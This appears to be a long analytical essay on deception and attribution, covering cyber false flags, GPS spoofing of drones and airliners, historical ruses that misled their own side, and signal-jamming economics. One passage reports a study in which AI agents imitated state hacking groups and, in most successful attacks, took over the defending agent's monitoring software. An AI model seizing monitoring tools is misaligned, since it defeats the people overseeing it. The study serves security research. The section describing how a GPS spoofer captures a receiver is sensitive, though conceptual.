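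A new way to identify an attacker with certainty can also make an attack more likely. Suppose American investigators learn of a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and can sometimes find it. Finding it makes them sure that North Korea is responsible, but when they don't find it, they start to wonder whether the alarm was false, even though they would previously have been willing to retaliate on the same evidence. In the paper's example, learning of the code raises the probability that North Korea attacks from 1/4 to 1/3.

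Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender should commit in advance to retaliating more after some kinds of attack, but perhaps less when the evidence is ambiguous. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, a shorter article for policymakers, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn that hitting back hard after every attack could punish the wrong party and escalate into a catastrophic conflict.

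The model leaves out such a conflict because the game ends when the defender retaliates. An innocent country struck by mistake never strikes back, and any wider war has to be counted in the fixed penalty for the mistake. This matters most for the finding that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal always strengthens deterrence. Such a weapon may frighten every attacker, but it also makes a successful false flag far more dangerous.

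Alliances face the same choice between letting attackers escape and punishing the innocent. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) studies how they might vote on retaliation. Averaged over many scenarios, a four-member alliance under majority rule retaliates with a probability of about 0.92, so an adversary would attack only if its gain were more than about 11.5 times its loss from retaliation. Voting can cancel out members' separate mistakes, but planted evidence may mislead all of them at once, especially if they share intelligence.

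### Imitation by AI agents

Forging the Olympic Destroyer evidence took skill, but AI may make such imitation easier. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves open whether AI will make attribution easier or harder overall. AI could help investigators sift far more evidence, but attribution will be harder if many attackers use similar AI tools or have those tools copy another attacker's style.

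In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents imitate five state hacking groups, three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and were given the groups' published profiles. Each then attacked a simulated network defended by another AI agent. The attackers broke into the company network in all ten attempts. In all ten attempts on the military network, the defenders either held it or fought to a stalemate. In the successful attacks, between 55 and 80 percent of the techniques an agent used were in the published profile of the group it was imitating.

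Balassone and colleagues argue that this fundamentally undermines efforts to identify attackers by their techniques, but that seems too strong. State groups share many techniques, so an attack that matches one profile well may match another nearly as well, and an investigator might not name the intended group. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents also took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to control the hacked machines, though this was not in any of the profiles. This shared behaviour makes the supposed groups harder to tell apart, but it might also help investigators recognise an AI agent. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agents, so they have an interest in showing that the agents are powerful.

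Still, a weaker result would also matter. In the example with X and Y, the victim stopped retaliating once it thought Y would plant evidence about one time in five. If imitating a state's hackers takes little more than a published profile and a capable model, a cautious government could quickly become that suspicious. A government that kept trusting the traces as before would punish more innocent countries.

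## What goes wrong when satellite navigation and other sensors are fed false signals?

An autopilot may act on a counterfeit satellite signal within a second, whereas investigators misled by planted evidence in a cyber attack have weeks to find the mistake. The deceiver also has little control over who receives the signal, since a transmitter meant for enemy drones reaches every airliner, ship and bus in range.

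### How a counterfeit signal captures a receiver

Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver notes when the signal arrives, works out how long it travelled and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. It needs signals from four satellites to solve for its three position coordinates and the error in its own clock, which is always slightly wrong. The measured distance to satellite *i* is |*x* − *s*ᵢ| + *cb*, where *x* is the receiver's position, *s*ᵢ the satellite's, *c* the speed of light and *b* the clock error. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a very small timing error produces a large position error.

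The signals cross more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive extremely weak. Hunt, in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, a CNN report, compares their strength to that of a couple of light bulbs. A careful attacker captures a receiver in four steps:

1. The attacker broadcasts copies of the satellite signals, timed to reach the target's antenna in step with the real ones.
2. The attacker raises the power until the copies are slightly stronger, and the receiver's tracking circuits settle on them.
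3. The attacker shifts the timing of the copies little by little, and the tracking circuits follow.
4. The computed position or time moves away from the truth while the receiver reports a healthy signal.

This works only if the attacker knows the target's position fairly precisely. Most military spoofing is cruder. Operators drown out the real signals until the receiver loses them, and when the receiver searches again, it locks on to the strong counterfeits.

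A single transmitter usually gives every receiver the same false position. Its counterfeit signals all take the same path to a given aircraft, so they arrive late by the same amount. The receiver treats this shared delay as an error in its own clock and computes the position the transmitter's operators chose. Twenty airliners spread over 100 kilometres may therefore all appear to be at the same airport.

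Radio jamming can also send a drone off course, because the drone must then rely on motion sensors whose errors build up. An airliner's crew can see that the signal is gone and turn to other instruments.

### Stray drones over the Baltic states

In the spring of 2026, Ukraine sent growing numbers of long-range drones against Russian refineries, ports and arms factories, some of them around the Baltic Sea. From March, several strayed into Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all members of NATO. One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station.

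On 7 May two drones crossed from Russia into Latvia and struck an oil depot at Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border. They damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody, according to *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026). French jets on NATO patrol took off but did not shoot the drones down. Latvian officials first said doing so would have endangered people on the ground, but the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, then said the armed forces must shoot such drones down. He resigned on 10 May, and the government collapsed the following week, though the coalition had been quarrelling over other matters for months.

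Another drone came down in Lithuania's Utena district, where officers found explosives on 17 May. Two days later, Estonian air surveillance detected a drone entering from Russia at noon. The Aviationist's *Romanian F-16s Shoot Down Rogue Drone in Estonian Airspace* (2026) reports that Romanian fighters already in the air for training identified it by sight and destroyed it with one missile at 12:14. This was the first time an allied jet had shot down a drone believed to be Ukrainian, and Ukraine apologised.

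On 20 May the Lithuanian army told people in Vilnius to take shelter. The airport closed, trains stopped, and guards took the president and prime minister to safe locations. Gulf Today's *Lithuanian lawmakers shelter, airport, train traffic suspended due to drone incursion* (2026) quotes the defence minister as saying that the drone had come from Latvia, and reports that NATO jets could not find it. Newsday (2026), carrying an Associated Press story, instead traces the alarm to drone activity in Belarus, which the Belarusian armed forces had warned Lithuania about. The head of Lithuania's crisis centre thought the object was either a combat drone or a decoy drone built to draw air-defence fire, but he could not say where it came from. The evidence was a radar track and the warning from Belarus, which is not enough to tell whether spoofing was involved.

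A week later Lithuania's communications regulator said that Russia had increased its spoofing antennae in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, from three in early 2025 to 36. The regulator's deputy head put their range at 450 kilometres but did not explain how it was measured, according to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026). Moscow has often denied such accusations.

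NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, called the alliance's response "calm, decisive and proportionate" and blamed Russia's war for the stray drones. NATO sent up jets but threatened no retaliation, and no member invoked the clause that treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all. Latvia and Lithuania asked for stronger air defences. The incidents continued, and on 8 June NATO fighters shot down a drone over Latvia (Zavadska, *NATO Fighters Shoot Down Drone Over Latvia Amid Air Alert*, 2026). On 3 October Vilnius airport closed again for less than an hour over a suspected drone from Belarus, according to Mediapool's *Дрон затвори летището на Вилнюс* (2026), a Bulgarian report based on Reuters.

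### Did Russia steer the drones there?

Kyiv has confirmed that it launched the drones that hit Latvia, and Lithuania has identified the drone in Utena as Ukrainian. Estonia reported heavy Russian spoofing and jamming when a drone crossed its border. Russian interference is therefore the most likely reason the drones went off course.

The claim that Russia sent the drones off course on purpose is weaker. On 19 May the Lithuanian foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, wrote that Russia was "deliberately redirecting" them, and Ukraine's foreign minister had said much the same after Rēzekne. Höller calls the Ukrainian statement the strongest public confirmation yet, but Ukraine had just damaged a friendly country's oil depot and had an interest in blaming Russia. The Lithuanian president's adviser said only that deliberate redirection was possible, according to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones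 fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, says some doubt remains and the intrusions may be a by-product of Russian defences. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, also attributes the drift to Russia's electronic defences, which Russia uses because it has too few conventional ones for the number of drones it faces.

An example suggests why throwing a drone off course is much easier than steering it. Suppose a drone flies north at 180 km/h along a programmed line, and a counterfeit signal makes its position appear to drift east at 18 km/h. The autopilot corrects by steering west. After two hours, the receiver still shows the drone on its line, but it is 36 kilometres to the west, nearly the distance from the Russian border to Rēzekne. To steer it this way, the operators would have to track the drone, adapt the signal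 to its movements and keep the drone in range for 360 kilometres, probably with a chain of transmitters.

A fixed false position takes no such effort. Russian operators might, for example, broadcast the position of an airport near St Petersburg to protect the port of Ust-Luga, west of the city. A drone bound for the port would compute the course from the airport to the port, roughly west, and keep flying it because its reported position would never change. It could end up in Estonia without anyone in Russia planning that. Operators who noticed the effect might also have let it continue, which would make it neither fully accidental nor fully intended.

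The Kaliningrad antennae probably did not steer the drones into Latvia and Estonia, although *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) says they did. Signals at satellite frequencies travel roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their range to about 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the transmitter and the receiver in metres. An antenna 100 metres up can reach an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 450 kilometres away, which matches the Lithuanian figure, but it can reach a drone at 300 metres from only about 110 kilometres away. Rēzekne is more than 300 kilometres from Kaliningrad. Transmitters in mainland Russia, closer to the drones' route, are a more likely source.

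Recordings from monitoring stations or a crashed drone's memory could settle much of this. A false position that changed to suit one drone's movements would be strong evidence that someone was steering it. The same fixed position on every receiver in the area would point to a general defence.

Whatever the intent, the spoofing harmed outsiders and created a route to escalation, even though it probably succeeded in protecting Russian targets. According to another Newsday (2026) story, on the day of the Estonian shoot-down Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed without evidence that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from the Baltic states, and warned that NATO membership would not protect Latvia from "just retribution". Atlantic Council's *How Russia exploits drone incursions in the Baltics* describes how Russian messaging presents stray drones as proof that the Baltic states are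 helping Ukraine. Some Russian officers may sincerely believe this, because a drone that wanders into Latvia, recovers its satellite signal and turns back towards its target would enter Russia from NATO airspace and look on radar as if it had been launched from Latvia.

### False alarms in the cockpit

Satellite navigation feeds many systems on a modern aircraft, so one receiver fed false signals can corrupt several instruments. The map may show the aircraft miles from its true path, and the clocks may show the wrong time. The ground-proximity warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. If a false position puts the aircraft low and beside a mountain, the system sounds the warning "Terrain ahead. Pull up!" even though the aircraft is at a safe height.

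Benoit Figuet, a Zurich researcher who runs a tracking site, told Hunt that interference affects about 900 flights a day. That is roughly 1 percent of the world's commercial flights, and few of the affected flights are in danger, because crews can use radar, motion sensors and ground beacons. Finland's transport agency received 421 reports in January and February 2026, about seven a day, up from fewer than five a day in 2025, though pilots may also have become more willing to report interference.

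The greater worry is that crews who hear many false warnings will ignore real ones. Ron Hay, who heads the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that colleagues hear false warnings so regularly that they are "becoming normalized". One pilot said crews sometimes switch the terrain alarm off. The US Federal Aviation Administration warns that crews who lose trust in a system may not easily regain it.

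Suppose that in every million flights there is one real terrain warning and one false one, and that spoofing then adds 98 false ones. Only one warning in 100 is now real. Obeying is still safer: if ignoring a real warning is 10,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary climb, then ignoring any given warning is, on average, about 100 times as harmful as obeying it. But few people can keep treating an alarm as urgent when it is wrong 99 times out of 100, and a pilot whose other instruments show a safe height has good reason to doubt it. The danger is that a pilot who is used to doubting warnings will ignore a real one, for example in a valley at night.

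### The air ambulance in New Mexico

Jamming can also put a crew in difficulty, even though it deceives nobody, as an accident in May 2026 shows. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) covers a Beech C90 air ambulance that left Roswell for Ruidoso shortly before midnight on 13 May with two pilots and two nurses aboard. The US military was jamming GPS in the area, and the crew's flight briefing included a notice about it.

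At 00:00 a controller told the pilots that they were 1,000 feet too high. They replied that they had lost GPS and needed a heading. They asked for a landing approach that depends on GPS, then about a minute later for one that uses ground transmitters. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS. The controller asked a supervisor to have the jamming stopped, and the supervisor contacted the military at about 00:05. By 00:08 tracking data from the plane had returned to normal and the crew reported seeing Ruidoso. The controller cleared them to land by sight. At about 00:10 the supervisor told the military that it could resume jamming. The night was moonless, and the Capitan Mountains lay between the plane and the airport. At 00:15, 14 minutes before the jamming was scheduled to end, the plane hit a ridge, and all four people aboard died.

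The investigators have not named a cause. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told the Associated Press that losing GPS should not bring down an aircraft and that there had to be "more to it than that", according to WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). One possible factor unrelated to jamming is that the airport's automatic weather station was out of service. Both instrument approaches required a local altimeter setting, so landing by sight may have been the only option permitted. The jammers were off when the crew chose to land by sight, but the earlier loss of GPS had added to their workload and changed their route.

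UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) says the board "held GPS jamming as a factor", which goes further than the preliminary report. The laboratory's Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in tests at the nearby White Sands range, says the army sometimes tests spoofing there and surrounds the range with powerful jammers to keep the counterfeit signals from misleading civilian aircraft. He thinks the plane probably met this protective jamming. If so, the army had sensibly chosen to leave pilots without a GPS position rather than give them a false one, but the jamming was also dangerous.

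Lisa Dyer, director of a GPS industry group, said that a government safety database includes military tests that nobody had warned pilots about (Vincent, *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians*, 2026). In other cases, problems occurred despite a warning.

### Mistaken targets and forged ship tracks

Interference can also keep an aircraft in range of weapons fired at other targets. On 25 December 2024 Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, from Baku to Grozny in Russia, lost GPS and received "pull up" warnings near its destination. Fog made it hard to land with ground beacons, and after two failed attempts the crew turned back. The aircraft then lost its main controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin said Russian missiles fired at a Ukrainian drone had exploded near the airliner.

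Figuet does not consider GPS interference the main cause, but thinks it prevented the landing. Ramsey Faragher, of Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, told Hunt that the flight would very likely have landed an hour earlier without the interference. Fog was also partly to blame. According to Putin, the gunners were aiming at a drone and did not mistake the airliner for one. But the effort to stop drones both delayed the aircraft and put missiles beside it.

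On 17 September 2018, a Syrian air-defence crew mistakenly shot down a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance aircraft, killing all 15 people aboard. Israeli fighters had just bombed a site near Latakia. The Russian defence ministry said that they had used the larger aircraft as cover, and that Israel had given less than a minute's warning and named the wrong area. Israel replied that its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the missile was launched, and that the Syrians had fired without checking for Russian aircraft. Putin at first spoke of a chain of tragic accidents. Only the Russian account involves deception, and neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute. Within weeks, Russia gave Syria more modern S-300 missiles and announced that it would jam satellite navigation off the Syrian coast. These measures were a setback for Israel whether it had used the Il-20 as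 cover or was only suspected of doing so.

A forger can make a ship appear to be somewhere it isn't without interfering with its instruments. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which cannot verify who sent a message. On 18 June 2021, public tracking sites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in Crimea, while harbour webcams showed both ships still at their moorings. Nobody has proved who forged the tracks. Five days later, Defender sailed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims. Russia said its forces had fired warning shots, which Britain denied. Russian radar operators could have checked the earlier track, so it was more likely to mislead journalists and the public than the fleet. But it made Defender appear to have already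 approached Crimea days before the real confrontation.

Spoofing a ship's GPS also misleads its neighbours, because the ship then broadcasts its false position through AIS. In the Strait of Hormuz the two shipping lanes are each only about 3.7 kilometres wide, so a small error can show a tanker in the path of oncoming traffic. Maritime jamming reached its highest recorded concentration in early 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, according to Gaur in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*. The article reports a higher risk of collisions but describes no particular one. Blame for a collision would be hard to establish. When two tankers collided near the strait in June 2025 amid heavy interference, the Emirati authorities attributed it to a navigational misjudgement.

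### Signatures, motion sensors and cross-checks

Satellites can sign their messages, as Europe's Galileo system began doing for the public in 2025. Each message carries a code made with a secret key, which the satellite publishes only about half a minute later. By the time a forger knows the key, receivers no longer accept new messages made with it. The method fails if the receiver's clock is badly wrong, and it cannot stop an attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them slightly late. The method is also slow to reach aircraft. Humphreys says certified aviation receivers contain technology more than a decade old because the approval process is so onerous.

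Signatures don't prevent jamming, so an army facing better-protected drones could simply drown out the signal. That army would find it harder to steer the drones, but they might stray just as often.

Motion sensors need no outside signal, but their errors accumulate. An airliner's inertial system drifts by roughly two kilometres an hour. A cheap drone sensor that misreads acceleration by 0.01 metres per second squared gives a position that is wrong by 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes (½ × 0.01 × 600² metres). These sensors can expose a sudden jump in the satellite position, but an attacker can avoid detection by moving the false position no faster than the sensor's own error could grow. If the navigation computer keeps using GPS to correct the sensor, the computer's position estimate will gradually shift towards the false one.

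Cross-checking helps only when the sources are independent. If three independent instruments each fail once in 100 flights, all three fail together once in a million flights. A map, a clock and a terrain warning that all depend on one GPS receiver can fail together once in 100 flights, and their agreement will make the error more convincing. Radar, ground beacons and cameras provide independent checks on GPS. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its ground-based landing aids.

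Some precautions need no new equipment. Estonia asked Ukraine to route its drones as far from NATO territory as possible, and Belarus, though a Russian ally, passed on its warning before the Vilnius alert. International radio rules help less because they exclude military use.

Armed forces are adding artificial intelligence to drones so that they can navigate, and sometimes choose targets, without a radio link. Such a drone can ignore false satellite signals, but it may mistake one place for another, and attackers can also fool trained perception systems. Latvian officials have suggested that AI may have redirected two Ukrainian drones that crashed in nearly the same place, according to Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones*, though they had no direct confirmation of the cause.

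## How do deceivers mislead their own side?

A counterfeit satellite signal affects friendly receivers as well as hostile ones, and a false story can also reach both sides. Deception planners tell very few people the truth, so the rest of their government sees the same false evidence as the enemy and may later see the enemy's reaction without knowing what caused it.

The ninth rule in *Deception Maxims*, the Monkey's Paw, warns planners about unwanted side effects. It is named after a 1902 horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a couple use a magic paw to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

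### The invasion scare of 1916

In August 1916, while the British army was attacking on the Somme, British intelligence let Germany obtain a false plan for a landing on the Belgian coast. Germany, which held that coast, moved troops there to defend it. British agents saw the troops arriving and reported them to London. The authorities who read the reports did not know about the false plan, so they feared that Germany was about to invade England.

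Their reasoning was sound, given what they knew. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Germany is planning an invasion. He puts the chance of troops gathering on the coast at 90 percent if it is and 5 percent if it isn't. A report that troops have gathered there should raise his estimate to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49 percent. An officer who knows about the ruse might think there is an 80 percent chance of troops gathering even if no invasion is planned. For him, the same report raises the chance of an invasion only to about 6 percent.

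A mistake like this can escalate as each side reacts to preparations that its own actions caused. If the British had rushed men and boats to the east coast, German observers might have taken them for the landing force in the false plan and sent still more troops to Belgium.

An officer who doesn't know about their own side's deception has almost no chance of reading the enemy's response correctly. Even those who do know can get it wrong. The Allied planners who threatened Norway knew all about their own deception and still misread the German response.

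### Who needs to know

If each person who knows about a deception has a one-in-100 chance of giving it away, telling 10 people creates a risk of about 10 percent, and telling 100 creates a risk of about 63 percent. Planners therefore have good reason to keep the list short, but adding two people to a list of 10 raises the risk by only about two percentage points. In 1916 the two most useful people to add would have been the person who assessed the reports from Belgium and the person who would have ordered a response.

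Governments have often hidden their deceptions from people on their own side, including Israel's prime minister in the Lavon Affair, the CIA during the germ weapons deception, and many of Saddam Hussein's officers.

Keeping officials ignorant can also help a deception, because people who believe a story repeat it convincingly, but there is a danger that they will act on it too.

### Operation Starkey and the French Resistance

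Operation Starkey was part of Cockade, the unsuccessful attempt in 1943 to convince Germany that the Allies would cross the Channel that September. The Allies gathered ships and bombed targets around Boulogne. On 9 September, they sent a convoy towards the French coast, but it turned back before landing.

French resistance groups had been waiting for these signs. If they had believed the signs and risen against the Germans, no army would have come to support them, and many of their members would probably have been dead or in prison by the time of the real invasion nine months later. London could not safely tell them the truth, because German agents had penetrated several of their networks.

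The BBC therefore broadcast a warning to France. It claimed that the Germans were spreading rumours of an Allied invasion in order to provoke unrest and have an excuse for reprisals. It asked listeners to stay calm and promised to tell them when to act.

The warning was thus a second deception, aimed at friends, and the Germans could hear it too. A German who took it at face value would have concluded that no invasion was coming, the opposite of what Starkey was meant to suggest. A more suspicious listener might have taken the denial as a sign that an invasion was near. German intelligence already doubted that Britain had the resources for a landing, so it is hard to tell whether the broadcast weakened the ruse. Even if it did, the planners were probably right to accept a less convincing feint to protect the resistance.

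The operation still did great harm to French civilians. On 8 and 9 September, Allied bombers attacking German guns near Boulogne hit the town of Le Portel and killed several hundred people. The Allies dropped the bombs to support an invasion they did not intend to carry out, although no false belief caused the deaths.

### What the V-2 decoys gave away

Deception can unintentionally inform the enemy without misleading the deceiver's own side. Germany's decoy sites for its V-2 rockets gave the British a good estimate of how many rockets Germany had in stock.

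Decoys built in a fixed ratio to real sites can reveal how many weapons an army has. Suppose an army always builds three dummy sites for each real one and keeps ten rockets for each real site. An enemy who learns these ratios from a prisoner and counts 80 sites in photographs can work out that there are 20 real sites and 200 rockets, without knowing which sites are real. The decoys may still protect the rockets from bombing, but an irregular number of them would have given less away.

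### The missile target that carried explosives

In 1976 the U.S. Army began planning the Homing Overlay Experiment to find out whether an interceptor could locate a warhead with a heat-detecting infrared sensor and destroy it by collision. The Army ran four tests in 1983 and 1984, launching the targets from California and the interceptors from Kwajalein in the Pacific. The first three interceptors missed. The fourth, on 10 June 1984, hit its target about 160 kilometres above the ocean. The Pentagon hailed the hit as the first proof that President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against nuclear missiles often called Star Wars, was feasible.

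In August 1993 The New York Times quoted four unnamed former Reagan officials who said the Star Wars project had run a deception programme against Moscow and rigged the fourth test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, they said the false information had also reached Congress and helped persuade lawmakers to spend more. One military officer said the programme "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" and that people had used it improperly.

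*Reagan's great lie in the sky* (Usborne, 1993) quotes a Pentagon scientist who gave a different account. He said managers put radio beacons on both missiles because another failure would have cost the project hundreds of millions of dollars in funding from Congress. If he was right, lawmakers were the intended target and the deception worked. Only the officer's version describes a deception aimed at Moscow that misled the wrong people.

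Former officials denied the allegations. Caspar Weinberger, the former defense secretary, called the idea of a deception programme "quite absurd". The test's civilian director admitted that there were beacons but said they served only to track the missiles from the ground. In *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, the former defense official Frank Gaffney objected that the interceptor had no receiver that could home in on a beacon. Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defence, added that radio guidance would have required a different system that worked perfectly the first time, and that many engineers would have had to keep it secret.

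The General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, reviewed the records, and its *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) shows that both Weinberger and his accusers were partly wrong. A deception plan was in place for the first two tests. According to Stars and Stripes' *Star Wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive Soviets* (1994), the target carried explosives and sensors so that it would blow up even if the interceptor missed. The planners hoped to influence the arms control talks, Soviet spending on countermeasures and Soviet views of American missile defences. But the interceptors missed by too much for the deception to work, and the Pentagon dropped the plan before the third test.

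GAO found that the fourth hit was genuine. The interceptor found the target with its own infrared sensor and destroyed it by colliding with it. The Pentagon had made the target easier for the sensor to detect, which GAO considered reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would work. The Pentagon did not tell Congress about this change or the deception plan. Senator David Pryor, who had asked for the review, still believed the change was part of a pattern of deception.

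So the claim that Congress paid for a faked hit looks wrong, but the officer's worry was reasonable. If one of the first two interceptors had passed close to its target, the target would have exploded, and lawmakers who didn't know about the plan would have had the same reason as the Soviets to believe the interceptor had hit it. The Pentagon would then have had to either let them vote on funding based on a false result or tell them the secret.

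The wider allegations remain unresolved. GAO's five questions all concerned this one experiment, so its review neither confirms nor refutes the claim that other false data about the initiative reached Congress. The claim that the deception led the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures also rests on the unnamed officials. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, recalled a Russian politician telling him that the Americans had "accelerated our catastrophe by about five years". But McFarlane had asked about American security policy and the initiative in general, and the politician's answer did not address whether deception played any part.

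The abandoned plan may also have misled some of the people who worked on the project. GAO found that some of the deception equipment stayed on the target after the Pentagon dropped the plan. An engineer who knew that the target had once been fitted to fake a hit, but not that the plan had been dropped, would have had good reason to think the real hit was fake. This is speculation, since nobody has established how the four officials reached their view. If it is right, the cry-wolf effect occurred inside the deceiver's own organisation.

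### The CIA and *The Terror Network*

A planted story can also come back to the agency that planted it. In 1981 the American journalist Claire Sterling published *The Terror Network*, which argued that the Soviet Union helped terrorist groups in many countries but did not direct them all from one centre. According to *Croissant Theory at 40*, an article from CSTPV, a terrorism research centre at the University of St Andrews, some of her claims about Soviet links to Italy's Red Brigades "seem" to have originated in CIA disinformation. If so, some of what the CIA read in her book had come from the agency itself. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst of Soviet affairs, has gone further and said that the agency's propaganda created the whole idea of the terror network.

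Repetition makes this kind of error worse. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim is 10 percent likely to be true, then finds it in four newspapers. He considers each report three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 81:9, and he should be 90 percent sure. If all four papers copied a single story, the odds rise only to 3:9, or 25 percent. If his own agency invented that story, he has learned nothing and should stay at 10 percent. A book that collects such reports makes them look independent, and its author may be unable to tell that they are not.

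The narrower claim about the Red Brigades is plausible. The CIA did plant stories in foreign newspapers, and a Senate committee had warned in 1976 that such stories could reach American readers. Proving the claim would require tracing a particular planted story into Sterling's book, and the word "seem" suggests that the evidence isn't that strong. Goodman's claim is too sweeping, because the Soviet bloc did help some terrorists. In 1990, police found former members of West Germany's Red Army Faction living in East Germany, where the secret police had given them new identities.

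It is also unclear how much Sterling's book changed American opinion. A review for the CIA by Lincoln Gordon found "insufficient evidence" that the Soviet Union was the driving force behind nearly all international terrorism, so the book's influence on the agency had limits. CSTPV attributes the administration's continued belief in that claim to group-think, the tendency of a close group to stop questioning its shared views. William Casey, the director of the CIA, and other senior officials already tended to suspect Moscow and would probably have continued to do so without the book.

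### Coordinating a deception and ending it

American joint doctrine, the guidance shared by all the armed services, bars military deception that intentionally targets or misleads the American public, Congress or the news media. Because the ban covers only intentional deception, it would not cover the explosives on the missile target, which were meant for Soviet observers. Planners therefore also have to look for side effects. Doctrine has them coordinate with lawyers and with the staffs responsible for intelligence, electronic warfare, public affairs and the protection of secrets. An intelligence officer who knows the false story can warn colleagues not to read too much into the enemy's reaction, and a press officer who knows it can avoid repeating it.

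Before a deception begins, planners should also decide how it will end. They need plans for success, failure and exposure, and a commander with the authority to stop it. They must consider how to hide their methods from the enemy, since they may want to use them again. This often means saying nothing, which is usually enough in a battle because the real attack soon shows which story was false.

In peacetime there may be no such event, and the enemy may go on believing the story, as Soviet leaders did with the American germ weapons. The deceiver's own files can also preserve a false story long after the people who invented it have retired. A simple precaution would be to keep a secret register of planted stories that a few senior analysts could consult. With one, the CIA could have checked which of Sterling's claims, if any, it had planted itself.

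## Why manipulate a signal that everyone expects to be manipulated?

An agency could use a register of planted stories to discount its own inventions. Its opponents have no register, but they can often guess how much a rival exaggerates and discount that. Economists have shown that the rival will often keep exaggerating even though it gains nothing, because observers who expect exaggeration will underrate anyone who doesn't exaggerate. The result is a signal-jamming equilibrium (unrelated to radio jamming), a stable outcome in which everyone manipulates a signal, everyone allows for it and nobody is fooled.

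### Managers, share prices and predators

Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, a paper he first published in 1982, described a manager whose future pay depends on how talented employers think he is. Employers see only his output, which is the sum of talent, effort and luck. He can look more talented by working harder, but employers know this, so they work out how hard someone in his position would work and subtract it. Holmstrom wrote that the manager "cannot fool the market". He can't relax either, because employers would then subtract effort he had not made and conclude that he lacked talent. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in the paper, which left the results qualitatively the same.)

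Effort at least produces something, and Holmstrom found that under narrow assumptions, career worries lead managers to work exactly as hard as they should. The manipulation in Stein (1989), *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, only does harm. Managers who care about the share price can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for instance by spending less on client service. Investors can't see the cut, but they expect it, so they mark the earnings down.

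In Stein's model, managers keep cutting hidden investments until the last dollar gained this year costs (1 + *r*)/(1 − *π*) × (1 + *πα*/*r*) dollars next year. Here *r* is the return that investors require, *π* is the share of their stock that managers sell each year, and *α* is the weight of this year's earnings in forecasts of later ones. If *r* is 10 percent, *π* is 1 percent and *α* is one half, the cost is about 1.17 dollars. The managers therefore turn down hidden investments that return less than about 17 percent, although the company would gain from any that returned more than 10 percent.

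The term "signal jamming" appears in Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*. An established firm spoils a new competitor's profits, for example by cutting its own prices. The newcomer doesn't know how profitable it will be in the long run and uses its current profit to decide whether to stay in the market. The price cut interferes with the newcomer's judgement of itself. It isn't a bluff about the established firm's strength, which everyone already knows. The Stuxnet worm exploited a similar doubt when Iran blamed its own engineering for the broken centrifuges. Unlike the newcomer, Iran wasn't expecting sabotage and so didn't allow for it.

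### The equilibrium in numbers

Suppose a state's true strength, *θ*, varies around an average, *m*. Its rival sees a signal, such as the number of missiles on parade, equal to *θ* + *e* + *n*, where *e* is manipulation and *n* is random noise. The rival expects manipulation of *e*\* and estimates the state's strength as

*m* + *w*(signal − *e*\* − *m*).

The weight *w* is the variance of strength divided by the sum of the variances of strength and noise, so a signal that is mostly noise gets little weight. With equal variances, *w* is 0.5.

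Let the state's payoff be the rival's estimate minus the loss from manipulation, *e*²/2. A little more manipulation raises the estimate at the rate *w* and the loss at the rate *e*, so the state stops at *e* = *w* = 0.5, where it loses 0.5²/2 = 0.125. The rival can do the same calculation, so it subtracts the 0.5 it expects. Its estimate is then right on average, though noise still makes it too high or too low on any given day.

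The state has paid 0.125 for nothing. The table gives its payoff compared with a world in which nobody manipulates.

| | Rival expects none | Rival expects 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| State doesn't manipulate | 0 | −0.25 |
| State manipulates by 0.5 | +0.125 | −0.125 |

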